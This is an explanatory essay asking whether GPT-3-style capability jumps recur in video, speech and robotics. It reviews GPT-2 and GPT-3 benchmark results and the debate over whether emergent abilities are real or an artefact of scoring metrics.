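# Do GPT-3-style capability jumps recur in images, video, speech, music and robotics?

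## What people mean by a "GPT-3 moment"

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, which the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes it as having 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times more than any comparable earlier model. It could translate, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers when a user typed in a request or a few examples, although OpenAI had not trained it separately for any of these tasks. Until then, developers had mostly retrained a model for each new task, using thousands of labelled examples each time. People who work on video, speech and robots now speak of a "GPT-3 moment" when they think their field has reached a similar point or soon will, though they don't all mean the same point.

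### How a generative model learns

GPT-3 is a generative model, which means it was trained to produce data like its training data. Such data can be text, images, sound or robot movements, and researchers call each kind a modality. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that start out random. During training, the network predicts a hidden or corrupted part of some real data, and a computer measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction.

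In next-token prediction, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could follow. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of the whole sequence S, which has L tokens:

p(S) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1})

The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The formula doesn't require the tokens to be words. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a paper from the Chinese electronics firm Xiaomi about a speech model, uses the same formula for sequences that mix text and sound. A separate program turns each second of sound into 200 tokens and groups them into chunks of 32. The model then predicts the next chunk, which is about a sixth of a second of audio.

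Diffusion, common in image and video models, works by removing noise. The trainer takes a clean picture and mixes in random speckle:

noisy picture = a × clean picture + b × noise

The numbers a and b set how much the noise degrades the picture. The network takes the noisy picture as input and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the noise that was added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text description, until an image remains. It works on the whole picture at every step, whereas a language model generates one token at a time. This difference is also useful outside image generation. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes robot models that use a method related to diffusion to produce up to 50 movements in parallel.

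Neither exercise targets a specific task. Training rewards a next-token model only for predicting text correctly, and some of the text on the web happens to be translation.

### Scale, loss and prompts

Loss is the prediction error that training reduces. For next-token prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. For example, the loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, and falls to 0.69 if the probability rises to 0.5.

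*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists computation, data and model size as the three dimensions of scale. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before GPT-3, had 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text.

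A scaling law is a formula fitted to the smooth fall in loss as scale grows. In its simplest form, the loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a small number that researchers estimate from a series of models. If α were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in N would cut the loss by about a fifth. The law does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do at a given loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, asks, "How do we predict what emerges when?"

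The remaining terms describe how a model comes to do a particular task. Brown and colleagues explain them using English-to-French translation, and this section uses the same example.

| Term | Do the weights change? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, on broad data with no particular task in view | The model predicts the next token across a large part of the web, some of it in French |
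| Fine-tuning | Yes, on data for one task | The developer trains it further on thousands of English sentences with their French versions |
| Zero-shot | No | The user types "Translate English to French: cheese" |
| Few-shot | No | The user types a dozen English words with their French equivalents, then "cheese" |
| In-context learning | No | The model picks up from the prompt that a French word should come next |

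Brown and colleagues usually put between 10 and 100 examples in a few-shot prompt, about as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. In-context learning is the broader term, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) includes zero-shot prompting in it as the case with no examples. In other parts of machine learning, "few-shot" can also mean fine-tuning on a handful of examples, but in the GPT-3 usage the examples are in the prompt and the weights don't change.

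### Three uses of one phrase

In the technical sense, which is closest to what happened in 2020, a "GPT-3 moment" is when one model can do many kinds of task that nobody taught it, without retraining. *MiMo-Audio* claims "a 'GPT-3 moment' for the speech domain" because examples in the prompt were enough for its model to do tasks such as changing a speaker's voice. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in the same sense for Google's video model Veo 3, but more cautiously, calling it conceivable that machine vision will go through the change that language processing did. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are* makes a somewhat stronger claim, reporting these results as an early sign of such a moment.

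Other speakers mean that the output has become much better. When OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 in September 2025, it wrote of "the GPT‑3.5 moment for video", referring to the improved version of GPT-3 from 2022. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) bases its case on realism and control. In Sora 2, a basketball that misses the hoop bounces off the backboard, whereas in older systems it might jump into the hoop anyway. This is an improvement in a kind of video people were already asking for, and a model could improve in this way for years without learning to do any new kind of task.

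In commercial use, the phrase is usually "ChatGPT moment", after the chatbot that OpenAI put on the web in November 2022. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that "the ChatGPT moment for physical AI is nearly here", where physical AI means robots and other machines that act in the world. ChatGPT's success was mainly in how many people used it. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million users two months after launch. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* puts the number at more than 30 million at the same point, citing two people who knew the company's figures. Even the lower number was extraordinary for new software. The technology was not new, and some OpenAI employees had thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might bore people. Understanding AI places the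 breakthrough that mattered to researchers in 2020 and the one most people noticed in 2022.

Speakers shift from one meaning to another. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, used the phrase "GPT-3.5 moment for video" in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* as a reason for releasing the product to the public, turning a claim about quality into an argument about launch timing. (OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, less than seven months after Sora 2 came out, so a jump in quality does not guarantee a lasting product.) Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, takes Huang's remark about ChatGPT, drops the "Chat" in her headline, and cites factory installations and revenue as proof. According to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, Wang Xingxing, the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, instead ties a "ChatGPT moment" to a technical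 threshold, at which robots complete 80% of their tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places on spoken or written commands alone.

As a result, one field can have several dates for its GPT-3 moment. In robotics, Understanding AI puts it in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Three years later, Paxton (2026) saw only hints of one in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* places the field one generation before GPT-3. These writers may agree about what the robots can do and differ only in what they think GPT-3 represented.

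### Four tests for a GPT-3-style jump

It helps to define a GPT-3-style jump more strictly, as a gain in capability that is broad, appears without task-specific training, happens suddenly and results from scale. User numbers are not evidence of any of these four properties, and better-looking output counts as a broad gain only if the model can also do new kinds of tasks.

| Test | Evidence that would pass | Evidence that would fail |
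|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One model with fixed weights does many different kinds of task, on a list that includes its failures | A thousand convincing items of one kind, or a few chosen demonstrations |
| Untrained | Nobody put the task into training as a task, and a search of the training data does not turn up the test answers | The training data contains requests of that kind with their answers |
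| Suddenness | The score lies well above the line through earlier models | The score lies on the line, or there are too few earlier models to draw one |
| Scale | Small and large versions share design, data and method, and only the large ones succeed | The design, the data or the starting point changed along with the size |

Breadth depends on how one counts tasks and what one counts as success. *MiMo-Audio* lists changing the speaker, emotion and speed as three tasks, but they could also be counted as one, saying the same words in a different manner. Wiedemer and colleagues ran each of 62 tasks twelve times and took any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 has the ability. That is a reasonable way to look for abilities in a new kind of model, but it falls far short of showing that the model can do all 62 tasks dependably.

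"Untrained" is the hardest of the four to establish, because the training data can contain a task that nobody set out to teach. Some web pages, for example, put English sentences beside French ones. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for overlaps with their tests, and left out or marked the results that they thought overlap might have inflated. They also left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Outsiders often cannot search a commercial model's training data for overlaps. It can also be unclear which model solved a task. Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo 3 through a service in which a language model first rewrites each request, and they think the language model, not the video model, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For three of their main tasks, including mazes, they checked that a language model alone could not reliably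 find the answer from the picture.

The best evidence for the test of scale is a family of models that differ in size and little else. Brown and colleagues trained eight, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Few claims about other modalities have comparable evidence. Xiaomi's speech model comes in one size, 7 billion parameters, and was built from a finished text model, so its abilities may come partly from its earlier text training. RT-2 had billions of parameters where its predecessor RT-1 had 35 million, but it was also built on a model pretrained on web text and images. Understanding AI concludes that size mattered, which is plausible, but comparing those two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

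### Sudden against what?

A jump is a departure from a trend, so whether a gain counts as one depends on what progress is plotted against, usually model size, the amount of training data or time. The same gain can be sudden on one of these axes and gradual on another.

Suppose a test score rises by five points with every tenfold increase in parameters. Brown and colleagues report that the largest language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion by early 2020, which would raise the score by about eleven points in under two years. GPT-3 would then add another five in a single release. The whole rise follows a straight line when plotted against model size on a logarithmic scale, but the last five points look like a leap when plotted against date because OpenAI paid for a tenfold increase all at once.

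Measuring capability against the amount of training data gives a different picture, since researchers can test one model repeatedly while it trains. *MiMo-Audio* reports scores near zero on several speech tasks until the model had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, followed by a steep rise. This change is sudden, but it comes from a single model, so it doesn't show whether a model half as large would have made the same jump later, or never. The public would not have seen the jump, because it happened during training and users only get the finished model.

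Most commentary measures progress by calendar date, the least exact axis. Google announced Veo 2 and Veo 3 five months apart but released them three months apart, so the apparent speed of progress depends on which dates one picks. Measuring by date also makes it easy to judge a gain against what people had expected. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, controlled robot arms so well that it "kind of shocked people", as a doctoral student told Understanding Robots in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Wang had said in August that his robot breakthrough might take a decade; after Astra he said one or two years. Such surprise is evidence about the forecasters, but it is weak evidence about the trend unless someone had projected the trend beforehand.

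GPT-3 divided observers in this way. In the 2021 discussion summary, one person said that the growth of abilities with scale seemed so steady and predictable that it "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a "qualitative leap" over GPT-2 that the standard tests had largely missed, and reports that returns were still not shrinking at 100 billion parameters, contrary to its author's expectation.

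## Language: what changed from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Whether GPT-3 was a leap or just continued an existing trend depends partly on how much GPT-2 could already do. When OpenAI described GPT-2 in 2019, it was already testing the idea that GPT-3 later made famous, that a program trained only to continue text might also learn to do useful tasks.

### GPT-2 and the tasks already in the text

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) speculated that a large enough language model would learn to carry out tasks demonstrated in its training text, because this helps it predict the next words. Training for a single task teaches a model the probability of an output given an input, p(output | input). A general system's output must also depend on the task, so it needs p(output | input, task). Text can contain the task, input and output in one string, for example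 "translate to French", then an English sentence, then the French one. A model that predicts this string as well as possible must also predict the French part as well as possible, which amounts to translating. Web pages rarely set out a task so explicitly, but some include translations in passing, as when a man called Burr says he dislikes the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"

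To get varied training text, OpenAI downloaded pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept only links with at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading, and removed Wikipedia pages. This left about 8 million documents. OpenAI trained four models on them, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 is the largest.

GPT-2 did best at predicting text, the task closest to its training. Without fine-tuning, it beat the best published results on seven of eight benchmarks for this task. On CoQA, which tests question answering in conversations about a passage, it scored 55, compared with about 89 for people. That score matched or beat three of four earlier systems trained on more than 127,000 examples.

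GPT-2 could barely do some of the other tasks. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" (web shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article, it wrote something that looked like a summary but scored hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions collection. Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, tried a hundred of them and got 14 right, though he reported 17 by counting three he felt he should have known.

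The translation result surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 scored 11.5 for French to English on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. The best system that had learned without paired sentences scored 33.5. The researchers called GPT-2's zero-shot results "far from use-able".

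Two aspects of the GPT-2 work pointed towards GPT-3. First, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and on Natural Questions GPT-2 got about five times as many answers right as the smallest of the four models. Second, some of the prompts contained solved examples. Brown and colleagues noted in a version of the GPT-3 paper that Radford's team had called all of its tests "zero-shot", although "one-shot" or "few-shot" would have better described the ones with examples. Few-shot prompting therefore existed in 2019, but nobody had systematically measured what the examples contributed.

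### A hundred times larger

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 almost the same design as GPT-2. The main change was that some of its layers, the network's successive processing stages, use only part of the preceding text. GPT-3 has 96 layers to GPT-2's 48 and can process twice as many tokens at once.

The training text changed more. OpenAI took 45 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept about 1% of it after filtering. It added a larger collection of Reddit-linked pages than GPT-2 had used, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often during training, so the Reddit-linked pages supplied 22% of the training examples although they were less than a twentieth the size of the Common Crawl portion. About 7% of the words were in languages other than English.

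*The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the computation for training GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the cost at roughly $5 million. The seven smaller models in the series were trained on the same data mixture and the same number of tokens, 300 billion each.

### How the prompts worked

In a few-shot test, software took solved examples at random, usually from the task's own training set, printed them one after another and added an unsolved one. One task that the team invented asks for the original word after someone has moved letters from its end to its beginning. A short prompt of this kind could look like this:

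```
Put the letters back in order to recover the word.
dengar = garden
ketmar = market
lyinevitab =
```

The correct continuation is "inevitably". With only one of the solved lines, this would be a one-shot prompt. The real few-shot test used 100 solved lines. For multiple-choice questions, the software attached each possible answer to the prompt in turn and chose the one the model gave the highest probability, usually after adjusting for length.

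LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows how examples in the prompt affect accuracy. The zero-shot version doesn't specify that the word must end the sentence, so the model may offer one that continues it. Brown and colleagues wrote the few-shot version as fill-in-the-blank exercises, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, while the smallest model's fell from 43% to 22%. Even GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because one was too few to make the format clear.

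### Eight sizes compared

Brown and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over 42 benchmarks. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the resulting chart shows that accuracy rose with model size in all three settings, and faster with a few examples than with none. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, since it mixes very different tasks.

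The GPT-3 paper also reports every model's score on SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language-understanding tasks. From the smallest model to the largest, the average score rose from 40.6 to 58.2 without examples (zero-shot) and from 50.2 to 73.2 with a few examples (few-shot), so the gap between the two grew from about 10 points to 15. Nearly half of the 15-point gap comes from one task, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Without examples, every model scored zero on WiC, although guessing would have given 50%, and with examples GPT-3 did little better than guessing. Averaged over the other seven tasks, the gap still grew from about four points to about nine. Larger models therefore made better use of examples, but the eight-task averages overstate how much the examples helped.

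The individual tasks differ far more than the averages suggest. Each column below shows a model 10 to 14 times larger than the one before, so a task that improved steadily with size would gain about the same number of points at every step.

| Few-shot score | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), % | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
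| Romanian to English, BLEU | 1.3 | 29.2 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| Moving letters back, % | 4.6 | 14.5 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| Removing inserted symbols, % | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition, % | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition, % | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Reversing a word, % | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The SuperGLUE average and the scores on the letter-moving task and trivia climb fairly evenly, though trivia slows a little at the end. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, beating the 68.0% of a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. But on Natural Questions it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of the best fine-tuned model that answered without looking up documents.

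Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, so much of that jump happened before the model reached GPT-3's size. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Nobody trained a model between those sizes, so the improvement could have been sudden or steep but steady. A sum also counts as correct only if every digit is right, which can make gradual improvement look abrupt, and researchers have since disputed how much of such jumps is real.

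Translation from Romanian improves most between the two smallest models, from 1 to 21 BLEU, and then levels off. If different abilities appear at different model sizes, the average over many tasks can rise smoothly even when scores on several of them do not. That may be why the overall chart looks so regular.

GPT-3 was much better at translating into English than out of it. Given examples, it scored 39.2 from French to English and 32.6 from English to French, but only 21.0 from English to Romanian, more than 10 points below earlier systems trained without paired sentences. Brown and colleagues suspect this was partly because they reused GPT-2's program for splitting text into tokens, which was developed for almost entirely English data.

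Examples mattered most for the word puzzles. GPT-3 could remove random symbols from between a word's letters 67% of the time with 100 examples, 45% with one, and 8% with none. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so this is some of the best evidence in the paper that the model was learning from the prompt and not just recognising a familiar task. The puzzles are also harder for a language model than they look, because its tokens often cover most of a word and it has to work out which letters each token contains.

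### Where GPT-3 failed

Brown and colleagues reported many weak results. On SuperGLUE's hidden test questions, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model, averaged 69.0 with 125,000 examples in all. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0, so a developer who needed the best performance on one of these tasks would still have fine-tuned a model.

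GPT-3 had particular trouble with tasks that compare two pieces of text, such as WiC and ANLI. ANLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3 did little better on the first of ANLI's three rounds, at 37%, but on the third it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned model. The team thought the design might be responsible, since GPT-3 reads only from left to right and can't go back over the first sentence after reading the second. This explanation was untested because they hadn't trained a model of this size that reads in both directions.

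GPT-3's reading comprehension was uneven. It scored 85 on CoQA, up from GPT-2's 55, but only 36.5 on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage. The best system scored 89.1 on DROP. On RACE, a set of secondary-school exam questions, GPT-3 got 47% right, compared with 90% for the best model. It also had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Its arithmetic became unreliable with longer numbers, with about 25% of four-digit sums correct and under 10% of five-digit sums.

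### Test questions in the training data

Radford and colleagues checked whether GPT-2's training text might include parts of the tests by searching it for eight-token sequences from them. For the common text-prediction benchmarks, they found an average of 3.2% of these sequences, less than the overlap between the benchmarks' test sets and their own training sets.

Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to delete passages from the training text that overlapped with benchmark test items, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead removed every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, and compared the score on the remaining items with the original score. This removed more than half the items from a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

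Many of the flagged items were harmless. In three reading tests the search flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case the team inspected, the training data contained the passage without the questions and answers. Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, was more troubling because 132 of its 273 problems were in the training text in some form. GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean remainder. The team marked that result with an asterisk and left out five other benchmarks because the training data contained nearly all of each one.

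Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the clean items in this check might happen to be easier, which would hide the benefit of memorisation. But the two effects seem unlikely to cancel out so neatly across dozens of tests. The team also searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the arithmetic test and found 17. GPT-3's mistakes included failing to carry a one, which suggests an imperfect procedure more than a memorised table.

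### How people read the result

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or press campaign, and according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, few researchers took much notice. Branwen thought they were missing something important. His hypothesis holds that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on a large enough scale, without elaborate new designs. He argued that GPT-3 supported this because OpenAI had enlarged a two-year-old design and obtained the ability to learn from a prompt, which nobody had built in.

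Branwen also suggested a mechanism that would explain a sudden rise in arithmetic ability on top of a smooth fall in loss. A network can store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so with little data, memorising is the easier way to reduce the loss. As the network sees more sums, the memorised list grows while the procedure stays the same size, and at some point the procedure becomes the easier way. This was a conjecture, since he had not looked inside the network, and he left open whether GPT-2 had been too small or had not trained for long enough on enough data.

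In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a language-processing specialist argues that GPT-2 had already made the interesting point, that a good enough language model could "do it all", and describes tricks such as "TL;DR:" as "weird and goofy" and nothing anyone would use in practice. A related objection is that the results continued known trends. GPT-2's scores had risen with size, larger models from other groups had brought further gains, and Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible beforehand that learning from examples would improve with size too.

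The sceptics are right about the averages, but their case is weaker for arithmetic and the symbol puzzle, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model, close to GPT-2 in size, got fewer than one answer in twenty right. Those scores gave no reason to expect that a larger model would get 100% on two-digit addition. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes zero-shot and few-shot ability as "mostly absent" in GPT-2, which fits these tasks well but is too strong for reading comprehension.

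Some of the excitement about GPT-3 came from the quality of its writing, but this was an improvement in a familiar task, since GPT-2 could already write news articles. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 Americans per model to judge whether short news articles were written by a person or by the model. Readers were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% of the time with GPT-3, when guessing would give 50%.

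### GPT-3 against the four tests

GPT-3 passes the test of breadth because it translated, answered questions, added numbers and solved word puzzles with one set of weights. The claim is more credible because the team also published failures instead of picking only the successes.

Nobody fine-tuned GPT-3 for any of these tasks, but its training prepared it for some more than others. It must have learned to translate from bilingual material in the training text, as Brown and colleagues say. It seems much more likely to have learned the word puzzles from the prompt.

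The evidence on scale is strong within the series of eight GPT-3 models, which shared their training data and differed in little besides size. It is weaker for the comparison with GPT-2, because the data changed too. With examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model answered 9.7% of Natural Questions correctly, more than twice GPT-2's score, although it was slightly smaller than GPT-2. One likely reason is that the questions draw heavily on Wikipedia, which Radford's team had removed from GPT-2's training data and Brown's team included in GPT-3's. On LAMBADA, both models scored about 63%. Part of the apparent leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore came from the change in training data.

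GPT-3 only partly passes the test of suddenness. Scores on addition and symbol removal rose far faster at large sizes than expected from the smaller models' results, but trivia scores and the benchmark averages did not. Requiring every ability to improve suddenly would rule out GPT-3, so that standard is too strict for judging other fields.

Prompting has since become the normal way to use a language model. In 2025, Xiaomi's team looked for the ability to work from a prompt in speech models, and Wiedemer and colleagues looked for it in video models.

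## Whether sudden jumps are real or made by the measure

GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped between its two largest sizes, while its average over many benchmarks rose steadily. Researchers later found similar jumps on many other tasks and began to argue about the cause. A jump can come from a sudden change in the model's ability, from the way researchers scored the answers, or from the gaps between the model sizes they tested.

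### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to a certain model size and then rises well above that level, so extending the line through the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The paper also calls this a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change of state, such as water freezing.

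Most of their examples come from five families of language models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Task | Family | Parameters at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
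| Maths word problems, with worked steps in the prompt | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

These sizes are approximate. "Appeared" means only that the score had risen above chance, and at 13 billion parameters GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten three-digit sums wrong. The gaps in size between models are also wide. Gopher came in versions of 7 billion and 280 billion parameters with nothing in between, so the ability to answer TruthfulQA questions could have appeared anywhere in that 40-fold range.

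Brown's team suspected that GPT-3 failed at WiC because it reads only from left to right. PaLM reads the same way, and its 62-billion-parameter version also failed, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained on the same number of tokens, beat guessing. A larger model was enough, without the new design that Brown's team had suggested.

To see how common jumps were, two members of Wei's team hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection written by many outside contributors. They judged that 58 tasks improved smoothly with model size and that 25 jumped with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model. Others jumped only with PaLM, and no model beat guessing on dozens more. Arithmetic had supplied some of the first examples of jumps, but a relatively small share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks jumped, which surprised the team.

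On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat random guessing where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had not. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data and design changes made the difference, and they did not claim that an ability needs a fixed number of parameters.

### Five digits, all or nothing

Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

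| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

Raising digit accuracy, p, from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only about three points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase half as large, adds more than forty. The slope of the whole-answer score, p⁵, is 5p⁴, so an extra percentage point of digit accuracy adds about 0.3 points when p is 0.5 and about 4 points when p is 0.95.

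The top row shows another problem. A model that gets 20% of digits right is doing better than the 10% expected from guessing. But on a test of 2,000 sums, it would average less than one fully correct answer, so the chart would probably show zero.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect explains many of the reported jumps. They start from a scaling law in which the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability of the right token, p = exp(−loss), rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, the score is about p^L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply. Counting the wrong tokens in the same model's answers instead gives a score of about L × (1 − p), which changes much more evenly. The p^L formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. They acknowledge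 that this is false, but found that the curves still resembled the published ones.

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because the usual scoring gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 5% to 49% leaves the score unchanged, but raising it from 49% to 51% adds a point.

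### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer's team tested four versions of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in the prompt. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the scores improved steadily. With many more test questions, even the smallest version scored above chance on whole answers.

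"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the abilities listed as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under just two measures, multiple-choice scoring and exact match with the right answer. This count is only suggestive, because both are very common ways to score a test. A more direct check rescored several tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

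They also created jumps on purpose in small vision networks, choosing vision because they knew of no reported jumps there. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the error fell steadily as the networks got larger. When the team counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. Another set of networks labelled handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly, but the score seemed to jump when a network got credit only for labelling three in a row correctly.

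These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the known ones. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Schaeffer says, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." He and his coauthors are more careful in the paper, where they say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

The formula also allows a rough check on GPT-3's three-digit addition. If the score is p^L, its negative logarithm is L times the loss per token. Under a single scaling law, every tenfold increase in parameters should cut this negative logarithm by the same proportion. In Brown's results, it fell by about half between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 90% between 13 and 175 billion. The second step was slightly more than tenfold, but far too slightly to explain the difference. All-or-nothing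 scoring therefore makes the jump look steeper, but the underlying improvement also seems to have sped up. This is only an indication, because the calculation falsely assumes that errors are independent.

Wei's team had seen something similar in LaMDA. On three tasks that require a written answer, including a form of arithmetic, the loss was already improving in small models that got almost nothing right. These models were learning something the scores didn't reflect, as Schaeffer's team would expect. But the loss didn't improve perfectly regularly either, because its curve bent at about the model size where the scores began to rise sharply.

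### Jumps under smoother measures

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the mirage argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that later studies have questioned how generally the smoothing works.

Measures that give partial credit can still change abruptly, which weakens one early argument that the jumps are real. Wei's team had rescored three written-answer tasks with such measures, including BLEU, and still found jumps. Schaeffer's team later showed in simulations that BLEU can fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

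Du, Zeng and colleagues offer stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted the scores against loss instead of model size. When a small model late in training had the same loss as a large one early in training, the two scored about the same.

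On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models scored at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du's team looked at the probability that the models gave to the correct answer in the two exam collections. It showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with the questions. For a question with options A to D, the score is

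Brier score = (p_A − y_A)² + (p_B − y_B)² + (p_C − y_C)² + (p_D − y_D)²

where p is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on A averages 1.5 if each letter is correct equally often. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has used the question at all, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has become less confident in its guesses. In Du's experiments the score dropped below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

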